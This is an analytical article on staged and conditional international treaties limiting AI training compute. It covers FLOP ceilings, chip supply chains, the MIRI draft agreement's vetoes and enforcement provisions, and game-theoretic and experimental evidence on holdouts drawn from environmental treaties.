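# Staged and Conditional International Limits on AI Training Compute When Some Developers Stay Outside

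## What is being limited, and who might stay outside

An international compute limit is an agreement among states to forbid developers from training AI models with more than a set amount of computation, or to allow it only under licence or monitoring. Advocates fear that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, and want governments to hold back their training. States could start with a high limit and lower it later, and they could make the later reductions conditional on particular states or companies joining. Membership matters because a developer outside the agreement can keep training without these restrictions and may overtake developers inside it.

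No international limit on training compute was in force at the start of December 2026. The closest things to one were an unwritten understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on human involvement in military decisions (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) and company proposals for American law (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

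### Why count arithmetic

To train a model, computers perform an enormous number of additions and multiplications that adjust the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to fit the training data. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed, as the number of operations a chip or data centre performs each second.

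A developer can work out the total before training starts. For an ordinary language model a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a short piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data thus needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector can check that figure against the hardware, since

training compute = chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training.

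There is no comparable calculation for what a model will be able to do. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that represents its scientists' views and not the UN's, the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Compute is easier to limit. Frontier training requires it, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware takes up space and draws power, so others can notice it. Governments can also withhold chips, which they cannot do with an algorithm once someone has copied it.

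The supply of advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. According to the board, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Regulators could therefore use the physical supply chain to help enforce a rule about compute, but they would have no such supply chain for a rule about algorithms or data.

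### How high the ceiling should be

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of these, all from 2025, name a ceiling: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of what a violator would need, assuming Nvidia H100 chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 90 days.

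| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Lower tier above (FLOP) | H100 chips needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | 10^22, monitoring | about 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none stated | about 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | about 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, licence | about 320,000 |

The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The MIRI draft would prohibit the 100-billion-parameter model described above, while the other three proposals would permit it, two of them without requiring a licence.

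A low ceiling covers more of the dangerous models, but far more people have the means to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten read the evidence as showing that satellites reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, but may miss smaller ones. They caution that this figure rests on a single open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. If it is roughly right, a developer could break a ceiling of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP within three months in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably. The MIRI draft addresses this by requiring monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s.

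Miotti and colleagues limit computing speed to 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre limits it to 10^20 FLOP/s, both in addition to limits on total training compute. A data centre running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would delay even a developer that ignored the ban on large runs. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run would take under four months.

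A compute limit, wherever it is set, is an imperfect proxy for capability. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that members would have to lower it over time. Better training data can also improve capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its training data was selected more carefully. This example compares model size rather than training compute, and benchmarks capture only part of what a model can do, but it suggests that capability can't be reliably inferred from a single quantity.

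Developers can also improve a finished model with further training. The MIRI draft would separately ban such post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and Miotti and colleagues would require a new licence for any modification that raises a model's capabilities. A limit on training does not cover the computation a developer uses to run the model afterwards.

Researchers disagree about how much of this can be verified. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume fast algorithmic progress and training spread over many small data centres, and still judge that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The UN board reports that expert opinion on one method, building verification devices into chips, ranges from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

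### Who has the computing power

The newest estimate of AI compute by country draws on customs records and data on domestic production. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and about 18% elsewhere. An older count of large computing clusters, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The methods differ, so the lower figure in the newer estimate does not show that China's share fell.

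Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of 20.2 million AI chips, or 5.5%, to China. That count excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (chips of any make, converted into H100s by their peak speed) were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. That would put China's total near two million H100-equivalents, or about 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the world.

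The owners of AI hardware are often not its users. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train their models on; OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also finds that a lot of AI compute is used outside the top frontier laboratories, though those laboratories' share may grow much larger within a few years.

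All these shares can change quickly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. With steady growth at that rate, chips sold in the past twelve months account for about three-fifths of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country's share therefore shrinks within a year or two if it loses access to new chips, and can become significant just as fast if it starts buying in bulk.

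### Three kinds of outsider

A rival great power is the hardest outsider to deal with, because it has its own frontier developers and enough economic and military weight to resist pressure. China is the usual example. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* sets out China's motives to refuse. Chinese models are narrowing the gap, China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, and a slowdown now would impose a ceiling just as those advantages begin to matter. The article also calls a slowdown confined to American laboratories a "unilateral handicap". Its case for Chinese confidence should be weighed against China's limited chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main hope for domestic AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

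The great power that stays outside could equally be the United States. VOA reports that Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. An agreement without the United States would not cover most of the world's AI compute.

A state with little frontier capacity today would take longer to become a problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, as marginal in AI supercomputers. Such countries have engineers and money, and could buy the computing capacity they lack. How soon they matter depends on where the limit is set. If training runs above 10^27 FLOP are banned, a newcomer needs about 320,000 H100s to exceed the limit, nearly 2% of Stanford HAI's world total. With a limit of 10^24, it needs only 320, which a university could afford. Because a newcomer has to import its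 chips, members who control the supply have leverage over it that they lack over a great power with its own chip factories. Even a state that doesn't want to build frontier models could undermine the limits by hosting foreign companies that do.

A company can be outside the limit even when its state has signed the treaty, because the limit reaches the company only through that state's law and enforcement. If the law is late or weak, the company is in practice unbound. It can also move its training abroad. American cloud companies commonly build data centres in other countries, according to Epoch AI, and the UN board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to escape controls based on where the hardware is. Current American export controls also generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, Epoch AI notes. One training run may thus involve a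 developer, a chip owner and a building in three different countries, so an agreement has to specify which country's membership counts. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft restricts outsiders' access to members' cloud services.

### The parts of a conditional agreement

A stage is a period with its own set of obligations. It can end on a fixed date. For example, the ceiling might be 10^27 FLOP for two years and 10^26 after that. Members then know what is coming, but the tighter ceiling takes effect even if a major developer is still outside. A stage can also end when a specified event occurs, such as the completion of an inspection system. This is less risky for members, but the next stage may never begin.

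Under an accession condition, an agreement or a later stage of it binds nobody until certain states, or enough states, have joined. Drafters can name the required states, set a minimum number, or use a weighted threshold, which is a minimum share of some quantity that the members must hold together. Suppose that a limit takes effect once states with a given share of the world's AI compute have signed. A state is pivotal, meaning that the condition cannot be met without it, if all the other states together hold less than the required share. With the national shares above, the United States is pivotal at any threshold over 28%, and China only at thresholds over 90%, or over 94.5% if the agreement counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones. A threshold of 75% would therefore look neutral but require the United States to join and not China. Members who want to be sure that both have joined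 before the limit takes effect would do better to name them.

Other clauses change the limit after it takes effect. An escalator clause lets members loosen the limit when an outsider exceeds it. For example, if a non-member trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, members may do the same. This keeps members from falling behind, but it lets the outsider determine how far the limit rises, and it works only if members can find out what the outsider has done. A relaxation condition raises or ends the limit when a stated requirement is met, such as a safety standard for the models themselves, whether or not anyone has exceeded the limit.

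Supply denial means refusing outsiders the goods they need for the restricted activity, in this case chips and the machines that make them. Some of the cooperation this requires already exists for other purposes. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains and stopping the smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The declaration does not limit training, and neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, signed it.

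### Holdouts and vetoes

A holdout delays joining an agreement because it already benefits from the members' restraint or because it hopes for better terms. Meanwhile, it keeps training and shares in the safety that the members produce. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding pledge at a summit on military AI in February 2026, and that the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" there, in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while adversaries do not. A veto is one state's power to stop an agreement from starting, advancing or changing by refusing to join or consent. A state has this power wherever a rule requires its agreement.

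Suppose there are three states, A, B and C. A state that holds back loses 4 points in progress and gives each of the three, itself included, 3 points of added safety. If all three hold back, each ends up with 9 − 4 = 5. If the agreement instead starts as soon as any two have joined, and A and B join, they get 6 − 4 = 2 each, while C stays out, loses no progress and gets 6. C has no reason to join, and A and B would each rather have been the one outside.

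An accession condition, under which the limit binds nobody until all three have joined, solves this problem. C then chooses between 5 points inside and 0 outside, so it joins. But suppose C cares less about safety and gains only 1 point from each state's restraint. Joining would leave it with 3 − 4 = −1, so it refuses, and A and B lose the smaller agreement that would have given them 2 points each. The condition also gives bargaining power to a C that wants the agreement. A and B would each lose 5 points if C refused, so C can ask to be paid for joining.

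## A draft agreement led by the United States and China

One way to avoid bargaining with every possible holdout is to build an agreement around the two states that matter most, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a draft of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Its four authors work at MIRI, which expects that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They want governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think may take decades.

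The United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI compute, would lead the coalition. The draft agreement is meant as an illustration. Its numbers are guesses, and it leaves many details to annexes that governments would have to write.

### The limits

Developers would need advance approval for any training run between 10^22 FLOP and the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP would apply to models that already exist when the agreement begins. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could stop people from substantially improving them.

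Members would also have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is based on the training limits. Under the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. Someone who hid a cluster just below the threshold could do some unmonitored training but would struggle to complete a banned run. Owners could keep their chips and keep using them to run existing models.

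Scher and colleagues set the ceiling slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP), partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate has continued, a run at the ceiling in December 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used, so the margin is already gone. They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. If some of this research continued despite the ban, members would have to keep lowering the ceiling, which might not be possible under the voting rules.

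### Six stages without triggers

The authors do not expect governments to accept all of this at once. In an appendix, they describe six stages that lead up to the agreement and continue beyond it, and call this sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. It includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both governments start tracking AI chips and fund early research on verification. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions would fit in this stage.

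Stage two adds secure lines between senior officials and confidential yearly reports on each side's most consequential AI systems. The reports cover capabilities, hardware and the location of data centres, but leave out the algorithms and the models themselves. Each government also notifies the other before training runs above an agreed size. Other countries can start making voluntary disclosures in the same format.

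In stage three, the two governments negotiate the actual limits while their experts test whether inspectors can verify what chips are doing. The full agreement takes effect in stage four. In stage five, members use the halt to work on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the aims their developers intend) and on problems such as mass unemployment and the misuse of AI. Stage six is the cautious construction of superintelligence.

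The appendix gives no date or event that ends a stage. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more demanding steps as political will grows. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, suggests that this will might come from an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers. Members could not schedule any of these or write them into a treaty as a test for ending a stage.

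The stages depend on each other in practice. Governments need inventories of their chips before they can report on them, and they need working inspections before either will trust a ban. Drafters could turn these dependencies into conditions, for example by starting the ban once both governments certify that inspectors can detect a run above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues come closest to a formal condition for lifting the limits. They suggest waiting until alignment research has a record of success over several years, experts agree that its methods work, and a globally monitored project exists to develop the technology. They leave the exact content of these relaxation conditions open.

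None of the stages depends on a third country joining. Other states can join once the United States and China have an agreement, and the members then try to persuade the holdouts.

One part of the plan, the registration of existing chips, has fixed dates. Governments would find and start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years for the rest. The order makes sense because large clusters are both the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But the timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives members only 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. The paper also concedes that registering chips in steps would give states more opportunity to hide them.

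### How the agreement would begin

The draft's fifteen articles contain no rule for how or when the agreement enters into force, even though several deadlines run from that date, including the 120-day deadline for chips. They also contain no conditions for accession.

As written, the agreement needs both the United States and China to operate, but no other state. Article III names the two countries as the first members of the governing council, and Article IV requires inspectors from both to approve every monitored training run. The agreement therefore protects them from each other but offers no assurance to either about other developers.

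An earlier draft would have been far easier to bring into force. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, also proposed a ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation of models above 10^21, but his treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it. Two countries with no frontier developers could therefore bring it into force without slowing anyone down. If the first two were the United States and Britain, American companies would have to stop training above the cap while Chinese companies could continue.

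A government could protect itself from that outcome only by waiting to ratify until its rivals had. If the major powers all waited, the treaty would bind only the states with the least to give up. Early members would also give up more under Miotti's terms, because he would prohibit possessing and using models above the ceiling as well as developing them, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep running the models they have. Miotti would let a member leave after six months' notice.

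The newer draft lacks a provision that the agreement takes effect when both the United States and China have ratified it. One added sentence could supply this. It would let either country block the agreement from taking effect, a power the other articles already imply.

### Who can block what

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints, would coordinate inspections and update the technical rules. The Council could invite other members to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

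| Decision | Who can take it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors together | Either country's inspectors |
| Change a threshold permanently | Technical Body, by proposal to the Council | Either Council member |
| Change a threshold in an emergency, for 30 days | Director-General | Unclear |
| Order an inspection of a suspected site | Council | Either Council member |
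| Find that a member has broken the agreement | Council | Either Council member |
| Amend the agreement | Council | Either Council member |
| Use force to stop a project | Any member, on credible evidence | Nobody in advance; the Council reviews it afterwards |

The consensus rule leaves a gap in enforcement because a Council member keeps its vote when the suspected site is on its own territory. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection at home, or a finding that it had cheated. The draft agreement partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent intelligence efforts, to which the Technical Body would pass everything it learns. Satellites and informants may reveal a secret data centre, but the country where it is located could still block an inspection.

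Ordinary members would have much less protection. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, and the other members could only send it recommendations. A state that disliked an amendment could leave, but it would have to give up its AI chips.

### A dispute over lowering the ceiling

Suppose some research continues despite the ban, and tests show that developers can now do with 3 × 10^23 FLOP what used to take 10^24. On 1 March the Director-General uses the emergency power to lower the ceiling to 3 × 10^23. A company that had planned a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP must wait. The United States wants to make the change permanent, but China objects because its developers specialise in efficient models of about that size. The change needs approval from both Council members to last beyond thirty days, so it lapses and the ceiling returns to 10^24. With 1,000 H100s, the company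 could then finish its run in a week.

It would still need written approval from the inspectors, and the American inspectors could refuse. The United States could keep the lower ceiling in effect without China's consent by rejecting every run above 3 × 10^23 FLOP. China could respond by rejecting American runs. The two countries might end up blocking all medium-sized training in every member state, which would serve the agreement's purpose but give both a reason to leave it.

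The United States would have less leverage in a dispute about where monitoring begins. If the Director-General had lowered the monitoring threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP and that emergency change then lapsed, training runs between the two thresholds would again need no approval, so American inspectors could not block them by withholding it. The same problem would arise in a dispute over how large a cluster must be before its owner has to declare it.

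Article III does not rule out imposing the same emergency change again on the thirty-first day. It also gives each Council member a general veto over the Technical Body's decisions but does not make clear whether a member could use it before the thirty days end.

Scher and colleagues regard the consensus rule as a strength, since neither power could loosen the limits alone under short-term pressure. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute can train more capable models, so a rule that makes the existing limit hard to change also helps whichever state wants those models. Drafters could instead let an emergency reduction stand until both members voted to lift it. The Director-General could then keep tighter limits in place indefinitely with the support of one power, and the other might refuse to sign on those terms.

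### Outsiders and departing members

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any state outside the agreement. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including modern smartphone processors. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would enforce the same training limits. The authors mention a complete ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

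Taiwan, where TSMC is based, needs special treatment because its political status makes ordinary membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and admit inspectors. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections this way without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If an outsider trained large models anyway, members would normally begin with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, Article XII would authorise "Protective Actions", including sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The acting state would have to keep its response necessary and proportionate, announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and refrain from seizing territory or overthrowing a government. Other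 members would promise not to retaliate.

A state could become a target well before it had anything resembling superintelligence. Under Article II, members would assume that any unauthorised run above the limits was aimed at superintelligence. That would include a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the total for DeepSeek-R1. On the authors' assumptions about chip speed, an outsider could complete this run with 200 H100s in about four months. A strike might still be disproportionate, but the state that wanted to strike would make the first judgement about that.

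A member could withdraw if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms control. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either move its covered chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad into custody approved by the Council or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could face Protective Actions like any other outsider. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

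A small country that imports its chips might comply with the withdrawal terms. The United States seems much less likely to dismantle more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute, or ship it abroad, under the supervision of a Council whose only other member was China. The terms would therefore restrain the weaker members most, and a government that foresaw this might hesitate to join.

### The case for these terms

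Scher and colleagues argue that a halt with serious gaps would not last long enough. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, and Scher and colleagues say they do not know how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. But if alignment needs decades of work, the members would run short of time even if the estimates were far off.

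They also think a single violation could kill everyone, including people in countries that had kept to the limits, so they would have members act against outsiders rather than only promise not to help them. They expect that force would rarely be needed, because a coalition with both leading powers could offer security and supervised access to AI infrastructure. They think this would attract nearly all other states, and that sanctions could bring in some of the rest.

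The Council is small so that members can change the rules quickly. The paper argues that the explicit provision on force would make deterrence clearer and let the agreement set conditions on actions that frightened governments might take anyway. Withdrawal is meant to be difficult because one departure could set off a race among the remaining members.

Whether the agreement is worthwhile depends largely on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence would be. The authors think even a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify it. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they do not want to rely on that. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that a short pause would probably suffice, has less reason to accept the agreement's drawbacks. The authors list several, including the loss of useful AI capabilities, the end of the American lead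 and the risk that inspections will leak secrets.

### Legality, escalation and consent

Using force against states that never signed has a weak legal basis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had earlier proposed enforcing a similar ban with airstrikes if necessary. A commenter on his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-signatory unless that state has first attacked a member. The commenter added that Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was unlawful and so could not serve as a precedent.

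The UN Charter supports the objection, though it comes from a forum comment rather than a legal opinion. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Even lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack would have to interpret that right very broadly to cover a training run. Members can promise each other not to retaliate, but they cannot waive the rights of a state outside the agreement.

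The authors reply that states act to protect themselves regardless of precedent. They cite Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that governments are willing to take such action, but not that it is lawful. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but Russia, Britain and France, as permanent members, could then veto enforcement, as could the United States and China.

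A strike could also start a war, because a target outside the agreement has made no promise not to retaliate. Even between members, that promise is hard to believe. Article XII also covers violations by members, so it would oblige the United States not to retaliate if China, on credible evidence of a secret project, carried out a measured strike on an American data centre. MIRI argues that governments that understood the danger might attack one another even without an agreement, and that the draft gives them inspections and a dispute procedure to use first. This is a good reason to have an agreement, but a weaker reason to include the provision on force. A threat of airstrikes is most believable against countries that cannot hit back hard, and many of those import their AI chips, so members could constrain them by cutting off the supply.

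Scher and colleagues describe some options, left out of their draft, that would make it easier to stop a departing member without bombing it. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently disable the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. But the switches would let either country cripple much of the other's AI industry in an unrelated dispute, so both might refuse them.

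The MIRI draft acknowledges that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less at the outset, because development would pause only if a network of government AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. To be effective, it would also need both countries to take part. A commenter on that proposal pointed out that dominant states resist giving up an advantage or bearing costs they see as disproportionate, as large economies have done over climate change. This objection applies more strongly to the MIRI draft because the United States would give up its lead at once.

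MIRI responds that many policies lack political support until they suddenly gain it. Governments can also begin with the inexpensive early stages while support for a halt is still weak. The vetoes make the ceiling difficult to lower, but they may be necessary to get both powers to sign, since neither would have to accept a rule change it opposed.

Other strong states would get no such assurance. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling, would have to show its code and data to the Technical Body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. France would have no vote on the rules the inspectors applied. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will join only if membership serves their interests, and they leave seats on the Council open to negotiation. A seat might persuade France to join, but it would also give France a veto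 over lowering the ceiling.

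## Waiting for enough members: the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols

The MIRI draft needs only two particular countries to take effect. Environmental treaties usually take effect once a minimum number of states have ratified them, and some also require those states to account for a minimum share of the pollution. Economists have a standard model of what such thresholds can achieve, and both the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols had them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 nearly eliminated the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, took more than seven years to take effect, and for over three of those years Russia alone could have blocked it.

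### Ten states and a threshold

Suppose ten identical states can each choose to restrain themselves. A state that does so loses 10 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4. If k states restrain themselves, each of them ends up with 4k − 10, while each of the others gets 4k.

| States holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 30 |
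| 2 | −2 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 90 |
| 9 | 26 | 36 | 270 |
| 10 | 30 | none left | 300 |

No state chooses individually to hold back, however many others already do, because it would give up 10 for a benefit of 4. Two states acting together still lose, but three gain. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) gives the general rule that the smallest worthwhile group is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number of states. Here 10/4 = 2.5, so the group needs three states.

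A treaty that takes effect with three ratifications is stable at three members. If one leaves, the treaty lapses and that state gets 0 instead of 2. A fourth state would lower its payoff from 12 to 6 by joining, so it stays out. The ten states together gain 90 out of a possible 300, and 84 of that 90 goes to the seven that do nothing.

No country can be forced to join a treaty like this, and members can leave, so each member has to be better off inside it than outside. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied two models of treaties under these conditions and concluded from both that such treaties can do little to improve matters.

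A higher threshold seems to solve this problem. If the treaty binds nobody until all ten states have joined, each state's decision is pivotal, and it gets 30 if it joins and 0 if it stays out. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, let states choose the threshold before deciding whether to join. They found that a binding threshold can sustain a coalition of some, though not all, of the states. In the model that McEvoy and colleagues use, states that don't yet know who will be a member vote for the threshold with the highest expected payoff. With the numbers above, a state facing a threshold of k has a k in 10 chance of being a member and an expected payoff of 3k, so all ten would vote for a threshold of ten.

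But if nine states have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine can keep their condition and get nothing, or drop it and get 26 each. If the tenth expects them to drop it, it expects to get 36 by staying out instead of 30 by joining. The threshold therefore works only if the nine would refuse to proceed without the tenth. If they went ahead, one of the nine might hold out against the other eight, and so on until three were left. If one of those three held out, the other two would lose by continuing. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) point out in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* that players who care only about their own payoff never do better by rejecting a smaller group that would still benefit them, and sometimes do worse.

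The treaty text makes the refusal a little more believable, since the nine governments would have to negotiate and ratify a new agreement to avoid their own condition. That delays them but probably wouldn't stop them, because each has 26 points at stake.

### When an outsider races ahead

In this model, outsiders only free-ride on the members. A developer outside a compute limit could also overtake the members because they are holding back. Suppose each outsider lowers each member's payoff by h points in this way, but only while the agreement is in force. A member then gets 4k − 10 − h(10 − k).

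| Loss to each member from each outsider (h) | Smallest group that gains | What each of nine members gets if the tenth stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 26 |
| 3 | 6 | 23 |
| 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 30 | 10 | −4 |

Once h exceeds 26, nine members are better off with no agreement than with one that leaves the tenth state free to race. The threshold then becomes credible, because the nine would let the agreement fail if the tenth stayed out. The tenth state knows it will get 0 if it stays out and 30 if it joins, so it joins.

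This depends on where the harm comes from. If the outsider would build the same dangerous model whether or not the others held back, the nine suffer the damage either way and still gain 26 by going ahead with the limits. A fear of being overtaken can therefore make a refusal credible when a fear of catastrophe does not. Scher and colleagues mainly fear catastrophe, which fits their proposal to threaten outsiders rather than delay the halt until they join.

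The tenth state must also prefer the full agreement to an unrestrained race. In the model, the race is worth 0 to every state, but a state that expects to win and values winning at 40 will turn down the 30 it would get from the agreement. The nine will then refuse to proceed, as they said they would, so the tenth state can block the agreement.

Real states also differ from one another. Nine countries with frontier developers would lose little by going ahead without a tenth that has no AI chips, so a threshold that depends on the tenth joining isn't credible and only lets that country demand concessions for joining. Drafters can avoid this by using a weighted threshold or by naming the states that must join, as the nuclear test-ban treaty does.

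### What people do in experiments

People in laboratory experiments refuse profitable deals more often than the model predicts. Kosfeld and colleagues recruited 164 people in Amsterdam, put them in fixed groups of four and had them play 20 rounds. Each player received 20 points a round and could keep them or put them into a common fund. Every point in the fund gave each of the four players 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in another.

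Eighty-eight of the players could also form an organisation whose members had to pay in all 20 points, while the other 76 could not. Each of the 88 first said whether they would join. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organisation started only if all of them agreed to go ahead.

At the lower rate of return, three members were enough for each to gain. Each would earn about 23 points, compared with 20 if nobody paid in, while the fourth player would earn 44 by staying out. Players who thought only of their own earnings should have accepted this. Yet they went ahead only 23% of the time when exactly three people volunteered, compared with 69% when all four did. At the higher rate, where two members were enough, the figures were 37% and 91%. Of the 95 organisations that formed at the lower rate, 79 included everyone.

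Refusing to form a smaller organisation could also bring a holdout back. Kosfeld and colleagues follow four groups round by round. In each, one player dropped out at least once, and the other three rejected the smaller organisation and cut their own contributions. The player then rejoined in the next round, except in one group where the defection came in the last round. The researchers chose these four as illustrations, so the groups don't show how often the tactic succeeds.

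Because of this tactic, groups often failed to form an organisation, succeeding in only 43% of rounds at the lower rate and 60% at the higher one. Even so, at the lower rate, players who had the option contributed 10.6 points on average, about twice the 5.0 contributed by those without it. At the higher rate, the difference was small (14.1 against 12.4) and could easily be due to chance.

The experiment by McEvoy and colleagues is closer to a treaty, because the players chose their own threshold. Its 72 subjects also played 20 rounds, in groups of six. They could see each other's votes as they voted on how many members an agreement would need. Each then decided whether to join, while seeing a running count of how many others had. Joining cost 10 points, and each member's contribution was worth 4 to 5 points to every player.

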